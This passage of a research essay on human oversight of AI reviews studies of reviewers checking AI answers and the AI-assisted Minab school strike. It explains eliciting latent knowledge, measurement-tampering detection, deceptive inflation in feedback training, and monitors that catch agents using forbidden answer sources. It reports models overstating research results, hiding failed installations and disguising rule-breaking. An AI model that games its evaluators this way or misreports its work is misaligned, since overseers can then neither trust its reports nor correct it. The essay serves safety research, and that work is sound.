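Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a wrong explanation was worse than no help. The paragraphs did not have that effect, but people who read them were still close to guessing on the claims ChatGPT got wrong.

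Shared evidence may be part of the reason, since ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs. For 18.5% of the claims, the paragraphs lacked at least some of the evidence needed. ChatGPT's accuracy was 68% on those claims and 80% on the rest, and people's accuracy fell too. Some claims were also harder, since people who saw no evidence did 12 points worse where ChatGPT was wrong than where it was right. People who read the paragraphs did 25 points worse. The shared paragraphs could account for some of the difference, though groups of 16 are too small to measure it well.

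### Judges who saw only quotations

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without seeing the story itself. Two copies of an AI model read the story, which was several thousand words long, and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both copies could quote from it, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

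Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help and 78% with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on similarly difficult questions, so the judges came close to that without reading them.

Debate worked because each debater had the whole story and a reason to quote what the other had left out. Judges still went wrong mainly because they were missing evidence. In debates, this was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. With a single adviser, it was most often because the judges did not get the adviser to reveal the key passages.

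Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not find out. But verification only establishes that a sentence is in the document. A second AI system arguing against the bridge permit might well have found an omitted condition in the engineer's report. But if it searched the same folders, it would also have missed the new inspection, and every quotation of the old limit would have passed verification.

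### When reviewers can open the source

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of access to original sources. They gave 162 people details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong, because the researchers had asked the model for plausible false ones. One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last saw only an AI-written explanation.

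| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. People's correct judgements consist of the right answers they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. If exactly 30% of answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

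(acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) / 0.60

The explanation group accepted a share of (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60 ≈ 0.60 of the AI's wrong answers, so they caught about 40%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so it doesn't show how badly the explanations served people whose job was to find errors. The explanation group scored well mainly by accepting nearly all of the AI's answers, most of which were right.

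Irons and colleagues may have encouraged this by telling participants that "a different AI" would check each answer. But the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was told to justify the answers. Participants thought the check was independent when it was closer to a repeat of the first opinion. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped more, so the result is weak evidence against AI checkers in general.

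Reviewers who saw three paragraphs did about as well as those who saw the full article. They caught slightly more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, perhaps because they distrusted anything the paragraphs did not confirm. The full article seemed to help most with lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of a text. For these, it was clearly more helpful than the explanation, but its advantage over the paragraphs could have been chance.

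The study used short articles and members of the public, and professionals working with long documents might behave differently. A more important limit is that answers counted as right if they agreed with the article, just as they were judged against Wikipedia in Si and colleagues' experiment and against the story in Khan and colleagues'. These experiments show how well people can compare an answer with a source, but not how they would fare if the source itself were out of date.

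### Do reviewers look?

Access to the AI's context helps only reviewers who use it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, they could click to open two documents the system had used, then either accept the verdict or ask for more research. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Explanations seemed to reduce the need to look. In the group without them, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them.

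Participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of the right ones. All of them had access to the documents, so the experiment does not measure how much this helped. The researchers hid where the documents came from and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable, but many still wanted to know the source. Some tried to guess it from the writing style or took statistics as a sign of quality, although an outdated record can also contain many precise numbers.

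People look at sources much less when they have to follow a link. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for chatbots whose references were less accurate. Citations can make an answer more persuasive even if nobody reads them. According to research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), adding sources made people more confident in their answers. Checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on the AI, but some still relied on it too much.

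### Reports of experiments that an AI ran

A reviewer can become even more dependent on an AI system that does research, because the system produces its own evidence. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

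A reader with only the write-ups would have had trouble seeing how little the models had achieved. Epoch could compare the write-ups with the measured gains and with a human method whose benefit it already knew. Few research projects offer such comparisons. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most tests of AI researchers use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. On an open question, a reviewer would have to examine the raw results or repeat some of the experiments, and even the raw results are less useful if the system can affect how it is measured.

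### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can also make a reviewer too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who estimates an unknown quantity using her own evidence and an AI system's estimate. The AI's estimate is based partly on evidence she already has, but she treats it as entirely independent. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

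The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a higher precision means smaller errors. It uses four quantities:

- τ₀ is the precision of what she would assume before seeing any evidence.
- τ_H is the precision of her own evidence.
- τ_A is the precision of the AI's estimate.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that she already has.

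Her loss is the expected square of her error. Without the AI it is 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H). With the AI it is

1/T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss she would have if all the evidence were separate, and the second is the loss caused by the overlap.

Suppose τ₀ is 1 and the other two precisions are both 4. On her own, her loss is 1/5 = 0.20. If the AI has exactly the same evidence as she does, λ is 1, T is 9 and her loss becomes

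1/9 + 8/81 ≈ 0.21

The AI has made her slightly worse, because she counts the shared evidence twice. If the AI's evidence had been entirely new, her loss would have fallen to 0.11. With these precisions, the AI neither helps nor hurts her at an overlap of 90%. More generally, the AI always helps if less than half of its evidence overlaps with hers, but a weak AI with a large overlap does harm.

Her loss rises only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21, but her confidence changes far more. She believes her loss is 1/9, or 0.11, about half its true value. In practice, this overconfidence could do more damage than the extra error, because someone who feels sure has less reason to look for another source. The council officer might feel similarly sure after reading the engineer's report and then an AI summary of it.

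The model assumes that the shared evidence is imprecise but not systematically wrong. An officer who fully understood the overlap and gave the AI's agreement no weight would still believe the bridge could carry 44 tonnes. The model therefore explains false confidence better than false beliefs. Its numbers are also hypothetical, since Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research.

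Under the model's assumptions, the overlap between the person's errors and the AI's depends mainly on which evidence each can reach, and it stays roughly constant as the AI improves. As in the earlier calculation of how many errors a checker misses, giving the reviewer different evidence can reduce this overlap in a way that a better AI or a more careful reviewer cannot.

### The strike on a school in Minab

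On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. A Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 of the dead were children, according to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

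US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that it had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages more than one every 86 seconds, although many teams presumably worked at once.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account depends on officials who spoke to reporters. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of US reports, gives the main points. The military had identified the site as a military facility years before the strike. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too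 much reliance on AI.

If this account is right, evidence that could have saved the school existed but did not reach the people who approved the strike. A reviewer who compared a target recommendation with the old record, which had once been correct, would have found that they agreed. A recent satellite image would have been an independent check, and commercial companies were already selling such images.

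Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to CCTV. They could have taken the absence of a flag as a good sign, much as a 737 MAX pilot could have taken the missing "AOA DISAGREE" message to mean that the vanes agreed. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. The company has also said there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as Palantir intended but some users relied on a check it did not perform.

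Much about AI's role is still unknown. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. It also quotes David Petraeus, a retired US general, as saying in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry, and it leaves open what the person saw, how long they had and whether they could have looked at a newer image. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

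A paper target list with the same old entry could have led to the same strike, in which case the main fault would lie in the database. But Erfan reports that the military was relying on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. If those analysts would have looked at recent images, relying on AI contributed to the strike by removing an independent check, even if the AI passed on the database entry unchanged.

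The inquiry may not answer this soon. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

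### What a reviewer can add without new data

Even a reviewer who sees only the AI's context can do more than reread it, because people know things that are not in the file and can notice when two parts of it do not fit together. A council officer who drives over the bridge every morning may have seen the new weight sign. Pilots used the same kind of knowledge when they dismissed a terrain alarm at 32,000 feet because no mountain is that high.

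The experiments support this up to a point. Si and colleagues asked people how they had reached their decisions. Among those who saw only an explanation and rejected a wrong one, 41% had noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that confirmed it. Research experience can help even more. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the original authors rejected both results.

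Background knowledge can also mislead. When people in Si and colleagues' study wrongly rejected a correct explanation, 46% had relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One of them misremembered a fact about Alcatraz from a tour of the prison.

This is a good reason to choose reviewers who know the subject, because their knowledge is separate evidence. It is a weaker defence of review limited to the AI's context, because a stale record rarely contradicts itself and is usually plausible, since it used to be true. The council could not count on every bridge having an officer who had recently driven over it.

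### Giving reviewers separate evidence

The simplest remedy is to give reviewers access to the original documents, so they can catch misquotations and omitted conditions. The study by Irons and colleagues suggests that this access is most useful for summaries. The documents should be in the same window as the answer, since people opened them far more often there than through links. Each should show its source and the date someone last confirmed it. Small changes in how an answer presents its citations also seem to matter. In a test described in *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers opened more of the original papers when they could unfold each citation step by step than when they used an ordinary document chatbot.

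However, reading originals takes time that organisations often do not allow. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. The experts had the original answers and a model solution, so they did not lack evidence. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

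A separate search can find documents that the AI missed, though not changes that nobody has written down. The reviewer should write the query before reading the AI's answer, since the answer's wording may steer the search back to the same results. Searching a different collection also helps, as does looking for evidence against the recommendation. For the bridge, the reviewer could ask the inspection department for anything from the past year. A second AI system could do this work, but it would add little if it searched the same index with the same model.

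The strongest check is to compare a sample of answers with the world. The council could pick permits at random and send someone to read the sign on the bridge. If 2% of its records were stale, checking 100 of them would find at least one stale record with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The sample has to be random because stale records do not look suspicious. It is mainly useful for showing that the records are unreliable, so that the council can fix the process that keeps them up to date. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to correcting individual outputs in real time. Even if a check of 100 bridges found no errors, the error rate could still be about 3%.

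Sampling leaves most cases unchecked, so it suits decisions that people can reverse or repair. It would not have been enough at Minab, where a single stale record could kill more than 150 people. When a mistake could be that serious, someone needs to check every case against recent evidence from outside the system's records. For a target, that means at least a new image of the site.

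## Judging an AI system through sensors it can affect

A new image of a site is an independent check only if the system under review cannot affect what the image shows. The faults in the aviation accidents did not depend on what the pilots could see. Ice would have blocked Air France 447's pitot tubes however carefully the crew watched their displays. Birgenair 301's autopilot made its false speed reading worse by climbing, but nobody had trained it to make the display look right. When people train or select an AI system by how its results look, they favor actions that look good whether or not they work, so errors can accumulate where reviewers cannot see them.

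### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of locks, sensors and other devices. The owner watches through a camera but cannot follow most of what the devices do.

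The system chooses its actions using a program called the predictor. Given the camera's images so far and a possible plan, the predictor works out what the camera would show if the system carried out that plan. People judge whether the predicted video looks good. The system then searches through many plans and picks one whose video they would approve.

Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a diamond. The person judging the video cannot tell the two kinds apart. The predictor must somehow distinguish them, because it has to take the tampering into account to work out what a tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for such information, which is inside the system but not revealed by the predicted video.

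The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", a part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has calculated into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

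| Situation | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and in view | Yes | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Theft that the person can see | Yes | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Theft with clumsy tampering that the person notices | Yes | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Theft with tampering that the person cannot notice | No | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

In every training case the person's belief is true, so both reporters get full marks. They differ only in the last row, where nobody can supply a reliable answer to train on. If the people labelling the cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.

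Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. One of their examples is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can mark its answers about those, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot mark its answers about the sun. The theorem leaves open whether such training often produces an honest system, and it does not cover methods that examine a system's internal workings.

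The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest strategy based on two worlds with identical camera images, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator, which answers as a person looking at the images would, has to give the same answer in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

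### Why more cameras help without settling the matter

More cameras make it harder to produce a convincing false picture, especially if they watch one another. They also help when tampering only partly succeeds. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues point out in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) that if a system interferes with only one of two cameras, the footage will not match, and the owner will know something is wrong.

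The difficulty is that the system searches for plans that look good. Suppose one plan in 10,000 really protects the diamond and one in 1,000 only makes the images look right. If the search picks at random among the plans that look right, the chance that it picks a misleading one is

(1/1,000) / (1/1,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 91%

Extra cameras that expose 99% of the misleading plans would cut this to 9%. But if the thieves get better and only one plan in a million really works, the chance goes back up to 91% with the same cameras. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the reliability of a set of cameras depends on how hard the task is and on which plans the system can find. By contrast, an aircraft vane that sticks on one flight in 1,000 misleads the crew on about one flight in 1,000, because nothing is searching for the flights on which it sticks.

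Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. They want a method that works even in the worst case, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it.

### Learning from evaluators who see only part of what happened

The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of results, a program infers a scoring rule from their choices, and further training adjusts the AI system to score well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did.

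In the model, an evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the result that seems better. The training program treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it learns to maximise the value that evaluators believe they are getting (the apparent score) instead of the true score.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the system that would be best by the true score:

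- In *deceptive inflation*, evaluators overestimate the results by more on average, and the apparent score is higher.
- In *overjustification*, evaluators underestimate the results by less on average, but the true score is lower because the system has paid too much to make a good impression.

A doctoral student is overjustifying when they spend a whole meeting proving how hard the past week's work was and leave no time to plan the next week's.

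Their main theorem is that if training settles on a system that looks best but is not best, and the best system does not look best, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is short. For any system,

apparent score − true score = average overestimate − average underestimate

The system that looks best has a higher apparent score and a lower true score than the truly best one, so its apparent score minus its true score is larger. That difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the system that looks best must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both.

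The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The model also assumes that evaluators' choices follow a simple formula and that the AI system cannot tell them directly what happened. Lang and colleagues consider the formula optimistic because real people's mistakes could make matters worse. The gap between the two scores would disappear if evaluators reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaves, but they would then have little need for the observations.

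In one of their examples, an AI agent installs a driver and may then try to install a second program. The evaluator sees only a log. With one choice of their numbers, a failed second installation is worth −5 if the log shows it and −6 if the agent hides it. Not trying is worth 0, but it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. An evaluator who sees that log and puts the probability of a hidden failure at *p* will score it at −6*p*. Hiding a failure therefore earns more than showing it when

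6*p* < 5, or *p* < 5/6 ≈ 83%

At a probability of 50%, the evaluator scores a hidden failure at −3, half its true penalty, and training rewards the agent for hiding it, which is called deceptive inflation.

At 90% suspicion, hiding a failure no longer benefits the agent, but stopping sensibly after the driver scores −5.4 because the log looks suspicious. That is worse than the −5 for a visible failure, so the agent learns to try the second installation even when it has only one chance in ten of working, which is overjustification. At any level of suspicion, the evaluator still needs a log that distinguishes sensible stopping from a hidden failure.

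Lang and colleagues tested whether a training program could allow for what evaluators cannot see, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. It produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information to identify what the evaluator wanted. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives conditions under which this ambiguity disappears, but concedes that nobody can realistically model people's beliefs precisely.

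### The 2023 tests of tampering detection

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built the first test sets for telling genuine successes from tampered measurements. In each of four tasks, a language model had several measurements of an outcome. The measurements were always right on simple, trusted examples, but on the others they sometimes all indicated success when the outcome had not occurred. The detection methods had no true answers to learn from on those other examples.

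Each method's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Task | Measurements | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| Is a diamond still in a simulated vault? | Three tests of the vault's contents | Best two methods scored 0.93 and 0.91 |
| Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | Three methods beat simple ones but were far from perfect |
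| Does a text meet a condition? | Three features of an edited version | Best method beat simple ones by a clear margin |
| Is a computer function correct? | Results of test cases | No method beat the simple ones |

In the most promising method, the researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise failed tampering, where the measurements disagreed. They hoped the same internal signs would appear when tampering succeeded and all the measurements agreed. In the vault task, with a threshold meant to miss 5% of the false successes, the classifier missed 3.8%.

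This may also be why the method did poorly on computer functions. An honest programmer's faulty function often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests is not a sign of tampering. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether the poor results came from weak methods or unrealistic data. They had also written the tampered examples in advance, so their results do not show how a detector would perform against a system rewarded during training for evading it.

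### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not produced a detector that works everywhere. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed distinguishing cases where a model predicts that the diamond will actually stay in place from cases where it predicts sensor tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a related idea. The researchers trained two models to answer correctly when some names appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule of thumb when others did. They then used detectors to look for unusual activity inside the models.

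The best detector averaged 0.94 on one model but only 0.79 on the other, and no detector worked for all models and tasks. Detection usually became harder with a larger set of names. The researchers suspected that detectors in the original test had partly been recognising a name instead of the faulty reasoning.

Another approach is to tell a model during training how easily its evaluator can be swayed. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* with a model learning to check one-digit sums. The evaluator sometimes rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. After training, they told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a description it had never been given before. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. But three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement,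 and people can check one-digit sums themselves, so the experiment is only a first step towards questions that people cannot check.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the strongest positive result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They trained three small language models to answer questions with a search tool. The models could also reach a source of correct answers that the rules forbade them to use. Before training, the models used this source less than 1% of the time. When training rewarded only the final answer, all three used it more than 99% of the time. The models presented the result as an ordinary search in 5% to 15% of cases, but mostly broke the rule openly.

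Li and colleagues then added a second model as a monitor, which read the full record of each task and had to quote evidence for any accusation. A fixed third model checked that the evidence supported the accusation, and a simple text comparison checked that the quotation was real. The monitor kept learning as the first model changed, and use of the forbidden source fell to about zero. With an untrained monitor, use remained between 25% and 97%. A smaller monitor could also supervise a larger model.

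This is good evidence that showing a reviewer more of the record can change what training rewards. It does not solve the vault problem, because the record contained the forbidden action in a form the monitor could learn to recognise. The vault's owner might have a full list of the system's actions and still not understand that one of them would fool the camera.

### Are these settings too idealised?

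Christiano and colleagues anticipated the objection that their example is too simple. They modelled both the predictor and the person as tidy networks of probabilities, and they agree that real systems will be messier. They reply that a training method meant to work in every case should at least work in an easy one. That is fair if the aim is a guarantee, but it does not show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

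The other studies simplify different things. Lang and colleagues' evaluator is a formula, and *RLHS* (2025) notes that Lang and colleagues' setting leaves out harm to the user after the interaction ends. In many detection experiments, researchers plant the behaviour they then try to detect. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) mentions an argument for studying censored models instead, because their hidden knowledge is real. Li and colleagues' models learned to break the rules without being shown examples, but only after the researchers had made a tempting shortcut available.

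Models have also misreported their work outside such experiments. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information, and Epoch AI found overstated results in two models' research reports in 2026. These cases suggest that the problem is not purely theoretical. They are weaker evidence that evaluators' rewards cause it, since a model can also overstate its results through poor judgement or by imitating human writing. The cases came to light because someone had enough other evidence to check the models' reports, so they are a poor guide to how often models misreport when nobody can check.
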